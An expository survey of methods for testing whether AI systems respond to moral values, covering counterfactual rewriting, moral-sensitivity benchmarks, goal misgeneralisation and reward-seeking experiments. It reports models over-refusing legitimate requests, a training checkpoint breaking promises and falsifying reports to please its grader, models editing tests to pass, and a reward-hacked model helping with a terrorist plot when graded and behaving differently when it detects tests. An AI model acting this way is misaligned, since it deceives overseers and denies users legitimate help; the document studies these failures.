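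A single rewrite doesn't solve this. In one experiment, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. The true effect of starting with a vowel on a review's score was presumably about zero. One review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. The rewriting model made it start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, although nobody had asked it to, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

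The remedy was to rewrite the text a second time. This made the review start with a vowel again but left the typos corrected, and the score was still −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, 0, because both have had their typos corrected. Across the whole collection, as the experimenters added more typos, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero while the errors in the other two estimates grew.

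Developers often worry that reward models favour long answers. On several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, so the apparent preference for length may largely reflect which texts people compared. One of these models, NCSOFT, was designed to correct an earlier model's biases, including its bias towards length. Reber and colleagues estimate that NCSOFT reduced the length bias less than it first appeared to, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

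The proof that the method works relies on two assumptions, both of which could fail for values. The first is that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. But a model asked to remove cruelty from a story might also shorten it, and a model asked to add cruelty might add vivid detail. The resulting difference in length would not cancel out.

The second assumption is that unintended changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the attribute. This can fail for C if a rewriter changes whether a worker is injured but always leaves the worker trapped. C then stops the machine for both versions, so the estimated effect of injury is zero even though C responds to injury.

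Double rewriting also can't show which changes were unintended. If the honest nurse's patient feels respected, that might be a side effect of the rewrite or part of what makes honesty good. The tester has to decide which it is, as with the injured worker's lost wages.

### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

We can ask whether a model notices the right features before asking whether its judgement depends on them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most test stories make these features too easy to notice. The stories usually leave out everything irrelevant, end with an explicit dilemma, and use verbs such as "steal", "lie" or "save" that signal what matters.

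Two experiments tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first, the models and members of the public analysed 12 published stories. Then 590 judges compared the answers in pairs without knowing who had written them. Among other things, they chose which answer better identified the morally important features. In the second, 586 judges compared answers about 12 new stories in the same way, but these stories had the loaded language removed and irrelevant details mixed in.

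On the published stories, four of the six models identified the important features significantly better than people, and none did worse. On the new stories, none did better and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer would beat a person's an estimated 53% of the time on the published stories and about 41% on the new ones. GPT-4o had an estimated advantage over people of 58% to 42% on the published stories, but no advantage on the new ones.

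This looks like evidence that the models had relied on cues, but the two experiments differed in several ways, any of which could have contributed to the result. The new stories were noisier, and the models could not have memorised them. The human answers came from different people, and the researchers had picked the best human answer to each story. The judges could also have relied on cues. Lazar, who worked on both experiments, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that length and style often sway human ratings of this sort.

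In a better-controlled test, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 short cases, each in a clean version and in versions with noise. The noise was an unrelated emotional or neutral story, irrelevant detail inside the case, or somebody else's chat history placed before it. The models listed the morally relevant features of each version. To compare the lists without a human judge, the researchers used a program that converts text into numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The maximum similarity is 1.

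The average similarity between answers with and without the noise was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. Answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the noise left the features the models listed much the same. The scores of a far smaller model, with half a billion parameters, sometimes fell to the level of unrelated cases, which shows that the measure can detect failures. But the noise often changed how many features the models listed.

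Lazar concludes that the models "see right through the noise". We think this is roughly right for the kinds of noise tested, but similarity to an unrelated case is a weak baseline. If a model lists eight features of a clean case and, after noise is added, leaves out only the one that should decide the case, the other seven would still match and the score would remain high.

The experiment also covers only the second half of the two-part test, in which the value stays the same, so a model that answered every case with "harm, fairness and consent" would pass perfectly. Kilov and colleagues likewise call stability necessary but not sufficient. They rely on earlier studies to show that models do well on clean cases.

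The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since a model could produce a stable list that is still worse than a person's. The newer models may also be better. Both tests depend on someone's judgment of what counts as noise. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the source of the emotional stories, describes moral irrelevance as highly subjective and dependent on context. For the irrelevant details, two experts checked a sample of 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the additions didn't matter.

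### Answers that depend on the form of the question

In the experiments on noise, the models could answer at length. In many other studies they have to answer in a single word, and the form of the question can then change the verdict. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to 404 Media, the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

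The models showed a stronger preference for inaction than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model might answer "no" when asked whether it approves of breaking a promise to help a stranger, and "no" again when asked in a separate conversation whether it opposes doing so. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more everyday dilemmas, where human participants showed neither.

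In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' choices. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

These models may have had moral judgement that the questions did not reveal, because a yes/no question mixes several things together. "Yes" is a particular word, it is usually the first option listed, and it affirms whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these factors with a crossed design, using 20 dilemmas, ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and about 1.35 million questions.

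The calculation starts from a pair of questions about the same course of action. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it ("Do you approve?"), and *p*₋ the probability when "no" endorses it ("Do you oppose?"). Then

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 measures the model's stance, and

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋ measures the pull of the answer's form.

A model that firmly approves has *p*₊ = *p*₋ = 1, so *z* = 1 and *b* = 0. If a model always says "no", its answers contain no information about the dilemma, and it has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1, so *z* = 0 and *b* = −1.

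Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, came close to this, with an average *b* of −0.91, though Huang could not decode all of its answers. Huang also printed "no" before "yes" in half of the questions, which split this figure into −0.70 from a bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias toward the option printed last. When the model reasoned before answering, the total bias shrank by 0.70.

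GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, had an overall *b* of only −0.08, so a tester who just reversed the question would have found almost nothing wrong. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. This revealed a tendency of +0.42, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, to affirm whatever the question proposed. The model leaned towards approving when asked whether it approved, and towards opposing when asked whether it opposed. Other tendencies had hidden this one in the yes/no version.

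These biases were also hard to see in clear-cut dilemmas. When a model strongly favoured one course, the wording hardly affected its answer, and the bias showed mainly when its stance was close to neutral. The same could be true of other cues, so a tester who uses only obvious wrongs may miss a cue that would change the model's answer in a closer case.

Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had other models record which course of action each answer chose. The models chose one in 97.5% of these answers, and two families of judging models agreed on 99.3% of the classifications. The choices correlated strongly with the models' ratings of the same dilemmas, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So at least for these newer models, much of the instability came from how they were asked, and their underlying stance was fairly stable.

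However, a model can take a stable stance without relying on the right features. Huang changed the questions about the stories but not the stories themselves, so a model that had learned a fixed answer to each famous dilemma would also look stable.

### Unjust rules and refusals

Pattison and colleagues changed the moral content of requests to test whether models that refuse to help people break rules distinguish just rules from unjust ones. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help in the style of internet forum posts. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, the rule did not deserve to be obeyed, for example because officials had exceeded their powers, the rule was absurd, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. In one request, a journalist was trying to get around an authoritarian government's censorship.

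The paper tested 18 versions of models from seven families. The models helped with 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules and 24.6% of requests to evade defeated ones. The paper counts the other 75.4% of responses to defeated rules as refusals, including long, sympathetic answers that suggested a lawyer or a complaint but left the user unable to do what they had asked about.

The paper calls this pattern blind refusal. "Blind" seems a little too strong, because the models were about six times as likely to help when the rule didn't deserve obedience. Even then they usually didn't help, but they were responding to something connected with the rule's status.

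The models also differed a great deal in how often they helped. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests about defeated rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the requests about fair rules. Pattison and colleagues say that Grok 4 is more permissive without being more discriminating, but this depends on whether discrimination is measured as a difference or a ratio. The gap between its two rates is 24.5 percentage points, slightly larger than the average gap of about 20, but it was only 1.7 times as likely to help with a defeated rule as with a fair one. A tester should choose between the two measures before seeing the results.

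A model can also have a good reason to refuse that is unrelated to the rule. For example, helping someone past an unfair lock may involve teaching them to pick locks. An automated check flagged 57.4% of the requests about defeated rules as calling for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. The models still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests, but the gap between defeated and fair rules grew to 33.3 points. So some refusals probably reflected another value, and the models responded to injustice more clearly when that value was not involved.

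The requests about fair and unfair rules were also separate stories rather than minimal pairs, so they could differ in tone, detail or how sympathetic the user sounded. A stronger test would keep the journalist, the article and the request the same, and change only whether the censor had lawful authority and a good reason.

The models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of the cases with defeated rules and 4.5% of the controls. More than half of the refusals to help with a defeated rule included such a discussion. The model that classified the answers found these discussions more often than human reviewers did, so the true figures are probably lower. A model may therefore identify a rule as unjust and still refuse to help. To detect this, a test has to measure both moral analysis and refusals.

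Lazar describes another experiment in which models recognized better outcomes more reliably than they chose them. With Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, he wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last. For instance, somebody might rescue more people in each successive statement. The models put the statements in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then made the models choose between each statement and various unrelated ones. If a model's choices depended on how good the outcome was, it should have chosen statements higher on the ladder more often. The best models scored only between 70% and 80% on this consistency, although a model without the later stages of training scored 10%.

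This is a useful addition to the two-part test because it checks whether the response grows with the value. Lazar doesn't expect such forced choices to predict what models would do in real situations. A model could also correctly rank rescuing six people above rescuing five and still have no stable ranking of either against preserving a painting.

### Imitation

A language model is trained on a huge amount of moral argument, so it could reproduce the right answer to a dilemma, and the reasons people usually give for it, without those reasons influencing its choice. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, and in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* they propose two kinds of evaluation to address it.

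In an adversarial evaluation, the tester tries to show that the model is not competent by guessing which cues an imitator would have learned and building a case where they lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a man takes an umbrella from a café stand while the customer who left it there is in the toilet, but the umbrella belongs to the man and the customer had picked it up by mistake. This looks like theft, and a model that condemns the man for stealing has probably relied on the superficial resemblance. The actor in the orange vest is an adversarial test for A, and a trapped but uninjured worker is one for B.

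In a confirmatory evaluation, the tester looks for positive evidence that the right considerations produce the model's answers. The tester predicts how a competent model's answers would change as the relevant features change, then checks whether the tested model's answers change that way. For example, if the man took the umbrella by mistake, the model should rate this as less serious than theft, but its answer should still be that he ought to return the umbrella.

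Neither adversarial nor confirmatory tests are enough on their own. A model that is competent in ordinary cases could fail an adversarial one because it was confusing. A model could also pass every adversarial test and still depend on a cue the tester hadn't considered. Confirmatory tests make this less likely when they cover many different features, since a model relying on such a cue would have to get the whole pattern right.

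A pass is stronger evidence that a model is competent when an imitator would be less likely to pass. Suppose a competent model passes a test 95% of the time. If an imitator would pass an unfamiliar case only 30% of the time, a pass should raise an observer's confidence that the model is competent from 50% to 76%. If the case is so familiar that an imitator would pass 90% of the time, a pass should raise that confidence only to about 51%.

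### Familiar test cases

This is why training on similar cases weakens the evidence. Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas in Huang's experiment use the exact wording of published sources, and Huang considers it plausible that the models' training data included them. That matters less for Huang's question, because a model that had memorised the stories should still give the same verdict when the labels change. It would matter a great deal for any claim that the models understood the dilemmas.

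Writing new cases helps, but a new case can still be familiar. A new story about stealing medicine for a sick child, for example, resembles thousands of old ones. In the 2026 experiment on noise, GPT-5.4 wrote the cases from themes supplied by Claude Opus 4.6, and both were among the eight models tested. No model could have memorised these cases, but a model tends to write stories that follow the patterns it has learned, and its shortcuts may work best on those stories.

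Good tests also often become training material. Lazar's group labelled 190 video clips with the morally relevant features of each scene, and used those labels to help produce training data. The group hopes that models trained on the data will reason better about what they see and score higher on the group's own test. If the factory's owners retrained A on all eight combinations, it might turn into C, which would be a real improvement, or it might instead learn to recognise the actor who plays the injured worker. Its score on those eight combinations would be perfect either way, so the tester would need new examples, preferably with a different actor.

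### When a system recognises the test

A system can also behave well because it has detected a test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in many of its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars emitted far more on the road. Changing the speed or temperature in the laboratory would not have exposed this as long as the software still detected a test.

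In the factory example, whether a test is under way is a fourth feature. Four features give 16 situations, but the tester sees only the eight in which a test is under way. A controller can get all eight right and do anything in the others, so 2⁸ = 256 different rules would earn a perfect score. One of them stops the machine for harm during tests and for orange vests the rest of the time. More tests of the same kind would not rule it out, because a test would be under way in all of them.

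Test prompts give language models plenty of clues that they are tests. A tidy 100-word story that ends by asking for every morally relevant feature doesn't look much like an ordinary request. Lazar mentions this difficulty when discussing plans to extend the work on blind refusal to flagrantly unjust orders from clearly illegitimate regimes. The more extreme the request, the more it may look like a test, and a model that classifies a request as a likely test could refuse for that reason alone. Test recognition can therefore make a model look worse as well as better.

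Researchers have tried to make their tests look more natural. Pattison and colleagues asked for informal, somewhat emotional requests and rejected any that a model would not take for a genuine request for help. Kilov and colleagues placed real chat histories before some of their cases. Huang put each question in a separate conversation, so a model could not notice that it had just answered the same question with one word changed. These precautions probably help, but none of the three studies measured how often the models still suspected a test.

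Lazar suggests using records of real work by AI agents in which something morally relevant is known to have happened, and checking whether a model that reads them detects it. A model would have less reason to treat the events as staged. But nobody has varied the features in such records independently of each other. If everyone who got hurt that month was wearing an orange vest, the records can't be used to tell A from C any better than the original training data could.

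## What do tests that change the environment or the training show?

The factory controllers give one response to one camera image, so a tester can list all their responses in a table. Many other learned systems act over hundreds of steps. When a robot crosses a factory floor towards an injured worker, no single turn of its wheels shows whether it is heading for the worker or for the first-aid cabinet behind him. A tester may learn little about such a robot by changing one input at a time. Moving the cabinet or retraining the robot in a different factory often works better.

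### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour so that it earns more reward (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

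The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agents (systems that act) still got past the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents had kept their skills but used them to go to the wrong place. The term distinguishes this failure from cases where an agent can no longer do anything sensible in new surroundings.

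Moving the coin ruled out the coin as the agent's target, but the agent might still have been heading right, or heading for the wall that had always stood beside the coin. To tell these apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. The system also contained a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the learning of the network that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The two networks had learned different cues, so there may be no single answer to what the system as a whole was aiming at.

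In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When Langosco and colleagues made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. The agents had learned to pursue keys, a means to the reward, even when extra keys didn't help. Similarly, a robot that earned reward for treating injured workers might learn to hoard bandages.

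In CoinRun, agents missed the coin far less often when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere when the training coins were spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), let an agent keep learning in levels with moved coins, without telling it which actions earned reward there, and reported that it generalised correctly. Agents needed more varied training in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region where cheese could appear was quite large.

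Moving the coin after training tests the finished agent. Changing how often the coin is placed at random during training produces a different agent each time, so it shows what this way of training tends to produce. That is more useful to someone about to train a controller than to someone who has already bought one.

### Why one environment fits many goals

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor five squares long. It loses 1 point for each step, and the trial stops when it reaches either end. In training, an injured worker always lies at the right-hand end. One possible reward function gives 10 points for reaching the worker, and another gives 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, whether or not the worker is there.

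| | Total for going left | Total for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Worker on the right, reward for the worker | −2 | 8 |
| Worker on the right, reward for the right-hand end | −2 | 8 |
| Worker on the left, reward for the worker | 8 | −2 |
| Worker on the left, reward for the right-hand end | −2 | 8 |

The two functions agree on everything that can happen in training, and they recommend opposite directions once the worker is on the left.

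A robot could also gain something from both. Let *w* be the points it gets for the worker and *e* the points for the right-hand end, and assume it always takes the better option. If it goes right in training, we learn only that *w* + *e* > 0. If it still goes right when the worker is on the left, we learn that *e* > *w*. If we then start it one square closer to the worker and it still goes right, we learn that *e* − 3 > *w* − 1, or *e* > *w* + 2. Each environment rules out some reward functions but leaves more than one possible, which researchers call partial identification.

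The differences these tests leave undetected can matter a good deal. A robot with *e* = 10 and *w* = 0 behaves exactly like one with *e* = 10 and *w* = 5 in these three environments, though only the second gains anything by reaching the worker. To tell them apart, we need a longer corridor, with the worker one step to the left and the right-hand end seven steps away. The second robot then goes to the worker, because 5 − 1 is more than 10 − 7, and the first still leaves him there.

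Langosco and colleagues draw on a distinction that Amin and Singh made in 2016 between two sources of this uncertainty. The first is that some reward functions differ only in how we write them down. Doubling every reward in the corridor, including the penalty for each step, would not change the robot's behaviour, so a tester can ignore such differences. The second is that other reward functions would lead to different behaviour in environments that nobody has tried, and this is what makes agents run past coins.

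So far we have assumed that the robot is good at getting what its reward function favours. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) drops that assumption, which makes the problem much harder. A robot that always moves away from injured workers might be competently avoiding them, or it might be trying to reach them and choosing the worst route every time. Both explanations predict the same movements in every possible corridor, so testing more environments doesn't help. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, since "picks the best option, and dislikes reaching workers" is no simpler than "picks the worst option, and likes reaching workers". A list of the robot's movements that includes no goal also fits the behaviour.

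The tester therefore has to assume something about the agent's competence, but the agent's other behaviour can support that assumption. An agent that dodges every enemy in a CoinRun level could presumably have reached a coin in plain view, so it's unlikely that it was trying to reach the coin and failed. Langosco and colleagues turned this reasoning into a calculation for a small grid. They compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for an agent that reliably travelled to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that got stuck from a new starting point. But it considered only goals of the form "reach this square", and the researchers say it quickly becomes unworkable in large environments. Applying it to a chatbot would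 also require a list of the goals the chatbot might have, which nobody has.

### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, since it would charge something else if its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to block a pipe exactly does not, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider, and we don't say that it aims to stop the water.

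Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go with a probability of only 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with a probability of 0.30. The mouse goes right. To find out whether it does so for the sake of the cheese, the method proceeds as follows:

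1. List the variables (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) and the mechanism behind each one. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right.
2. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, choosing left succeeds 70% of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch. The same happens if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.
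3. Find out which of these things matter for their own sake, by cutting off their further effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice. Position was only a means. Its interest in cheese doesn't depend on anything further down the line.
4. Cut off the effects of the mouse's choice as well. If the decision rule then stops adapting to where the cheese is, the earlier changes happened because of what the choice would bring about.

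Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals under certain assumptions, mainly that the system finds the best policy in every version of the environment. A real learned system may fail to adapt because it learned badly, and the experimenter could mistake this for indifference.

The second step requires learning, so changing the input afterward is not enough. If we move the cheese once, after the mouse has formed its habits, the mouse will still go right because it can't know the cheese has moved. This test shows what rule the mouse follows, but not whether it would have learned a different one if the cheese had been elsewhere while it was learning.

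Most learned systems don't keep learning after training, so by this definition most of them are not agents. Kenton and colleagues compare them with a thermostat. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, the whole reinforcement learning process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't.

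If somebody rewired the factory machine so that the stop signal closed its jaws on whatever was inside, controllers A, B, C and D would all keep sending the signal. New controllers trained on the rewired machine, with a reward that depended on the workers' safety, would learn to leave it running when somebody was hurt. They would learn this whether they relied on injuries or on vests, as long as the two still went together. Retraining therefore shows that the reward steers the training process towards protecting workers, but it can't settle the question about harm because it doesn't show which features the resulting controller uses.

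It follows that C can respond to harm without aiming to prevent it. Controller E might also aim to prevent it. If somebody told E about the rewiring, it could work out that stopping had become dangerous and try something else without retraining. Language models can sometimes adapt this way too, so it is possible to ask about the aims of a finished model as well as those of the process that made it.

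### Doing something in order to prevent harm

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention using the same kind of counterfactual. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend the loss of the car, though he foresaw it.

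In the factory example, we can imagine a guard that is certain to free a trapped hand even while the machine runs. If E would then be just as willing to leave the machine running as to stop it, E had been stopping it to free hands. If E would still prefer to stop it, E must have had some other reason, such as getting credit for each stoppage.

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so Ward and colleagues allow a set of outcomes to be intended together, provided that the set contains nothing superfluous. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. A tester therefore needs to know how a system models its situation to identify what it intends. Ward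 and colleagues also define intention purely in terms of behaviour, but this definition matches their first one only if the agent chooses the best policy across changes in its environment.

Means count as intended under this definition. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there. Likewise, a controller that frees trapped hands only because doing so earns reward still intends to free them. Finding that a system intends to prevent harm therefore doesn't establish that it values preventing harm for its own sake. The third step of the mouse experiment would help test this. The experimenter would stop rewarding the controller for freeing hands and see whether it kept freeing them. The controller would have to be given a chance to learn that the reward had stopped.

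### Who does the model try to please?

Researchers have now run a similar experiment on language models. Developers train these models on programming and other tasks with a grader, an automated process that scores what the model does. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader will reward. The grader's approval corresponds to the orange vest. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

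They avoided simply telling the model in the prompt, because it might not believe them or might recognise a test. They trained it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, which described a grader that wanted one thing and an authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that wanted the opposite. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy. A second copy of the model got documents with the two preferences swapped. If *R* is how often a model shows some behaviour *f*, the measure is

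gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, leadership doesn't) − *R*(leadership wants *f*, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The test includes a second authority because, in earlier trials that mentioned only one, models inferred that other authorities would want the same thing, so it was unclear whom they were trying to please.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to favour a known authority and then tried to identify that authority. They succeeded every time on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the extra training was too weak to reverse that.

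The main experiment used saved copies, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers first measured trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during the run, while the relative influence of the other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and must then either break the promise or leave the task unfinished.

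| Runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint clearly fails the "stay" half of the test for responding to a value. Its behaviour changed between the two conditions even though the promise, the supervisor and the tool were the same, and so were the features that made the act dishonest. The leadership's wishes might also affect how bad it is to break the promise, but that should make breaking it more acceptable when the leadership wants the task done, and the model hardly ever broke it in that condition.

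A gap of zero wouldn't prove that a model is honest, since a model that breaks every promise would also have a gap of zero. The percentages are less reliable than the gaps because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint much more honest, probably by mentioning honesty so often.

The gap at one checkpoint is meant to describe the model at that checkpoint, but the extra documents change the model slightly. The inference holds only if they changed its beliefs about the authorities and little else, and Højmark and colleagues didn't check this broadly. The rise in the gap from early to late checkpoints is evidence about the training run, but it comes from a single run of one family of models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.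 Olmo may be different, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs, a possibility that Højmark and colleagues raise about any null result.

There is better evidence that rewarding models for cheating has this effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. For one model, the average gap in favour of the grader on a point of style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

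Such a tendency may also appear only in certain settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of the company's model Claude on the most badly flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. Like the normal model, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would help when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible. Someone who tested it only in ordinary conversation would have concluded that it responded to the harm.

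### Can variety go wrong?

The CoinRun results suggest that varying everything except the value during training can keep a system from relying on cues. If workers get hurt both with and without vests, in many factories, a controller that watches for vests will lose reward. But the controller may still learn to respond to something other than harm if doing so earns reward in all those factories.

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in some respects. Suppose that half of a model's attempts at a task have some trait, and that 60% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. If training simply made the model repeat its successes, the trait's share would rise from 50% to 60%, since 30 of every 50 successes have it. The Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the same answer:

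change in the trait's share = Cov(trait, success) / average success = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

A trait can spread during training without causing the success that is rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used this equation to track traits in small language models, and found that traits positively correlated with reward became more common while negatively correlated ones became rarer. A trait could not spread if it appeared in none of the model's attempts.

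Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common in training. One such pressure may be the variety of the training. *Physics of RL*, a blog post built around a toy mathematical model, presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If a system makes 10,000 practice attempts in one factory, where watching for vests is always rewarded, that habit is reinforced up to 10,000 times. If the attempts are instead spread evenly over a hundred factories, each with its own cue, a habit that works in only one factory is reinforced at most 100 times, but "do what the grader will score highly" can be rewarded in all 10,000 attempts. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start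 out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

That would be bad news for anyone who hopes that variety alone produces responsiveness to values, though the argument is less general than it looks. It explains why strategies that work everywhere displace local ones. Responding to harm also works everywhere, provided that the grader scores harm correctly, so it should benefit from variety as much as reward-seeking does. And a system has to be capable of a strategy before training can reinforce it. A CoinRun network probably has no notion of a grader, so varied levels could only push it towards the coin. Language models have read a great deal about both graders and harm by the time this kind of training starts. (Whether coping with enough environments forces a system to represent what it responds to is a question for theorems about such agents.)

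The two strategies lead to different actions when the grader makes mistakes, and the reward then favours the wrong one. Suppose the factory's grader covers only half of the floor and deducts points for every stoppage it classes as needless. If a worker gets trapped in the other half, a controller that responds to harm stops the machine and loses points, while one that follows the grader keeps it running and loses none. Adding a thousand such cases to the training would further reward following the grader if the same grader scored them. Højmark and colleagues likewise doubt that wider training can remove reward-seeking, because training does not penalise a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward.

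A tester can still use the example of the worker in the unseen half of the floor. People who know he is there can judge the controller's actions without feeding their judgments back as reward. But a language model might detect that someone else is watching and act as if the tester were also grading it.

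## What do tests that change internal states show?

Controllers C and D give the same outputs in every situation, so no one can tell them apart by showing them camera images. An engineer could distinguish them by opening them up, because only D contains a harm state, which the engineer can disconnect. Neural networks are much harder to take apart, but researchers can record every number inside them and change any of those numbers while the networks run. They usually target the hidden state, the vector of numbers a network holds at a given layer while processing an input.

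### Reading a property is not enough

The simplest way to look for information about harm in a hidden state is to train a probe, which is a small classifier. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total *w*·*h* + *b* is above zero.

Suppose C's hidden state consists of its two detector readings, (*i*, *t*), each 0 or 1. A probe with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −0.5 gives −0.5 for a safe worker, 0.5 for one who is injured or trapped, and 1.5 for one who is both. The probe detects harm perfectly by adding the readings, which nothing in C does. A probe can also find information that the system never uses. C's camera image shows whether a worker is wearing a vest, so a probe could learn to detect vests from the image, though vests have no effect on what C does. This is why Harding's criteria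 for representation require that the system use the information.

Testing for use means changing the hidden state and seeing what happens to the output. One way is removal, which deletes part of the state or replaces it with its average over many inputs. If a probe has found a direction in the space of hidden states, written as a vector *d* of length 1, the researcher can remove just that direction by replacing *h* with

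*h* − (*d*·*h*)*d*.

The other way is patching, which copies part of the state from one run into another. The researcher runs the network on a source input, saves its state, and then runs it on a base input with the saved numbers in place of its own. To patch only along *d*, the researcher replaces the base state with

*h*(base) + (*d*·*h*(source) − *d*·*h*(base))*d*.

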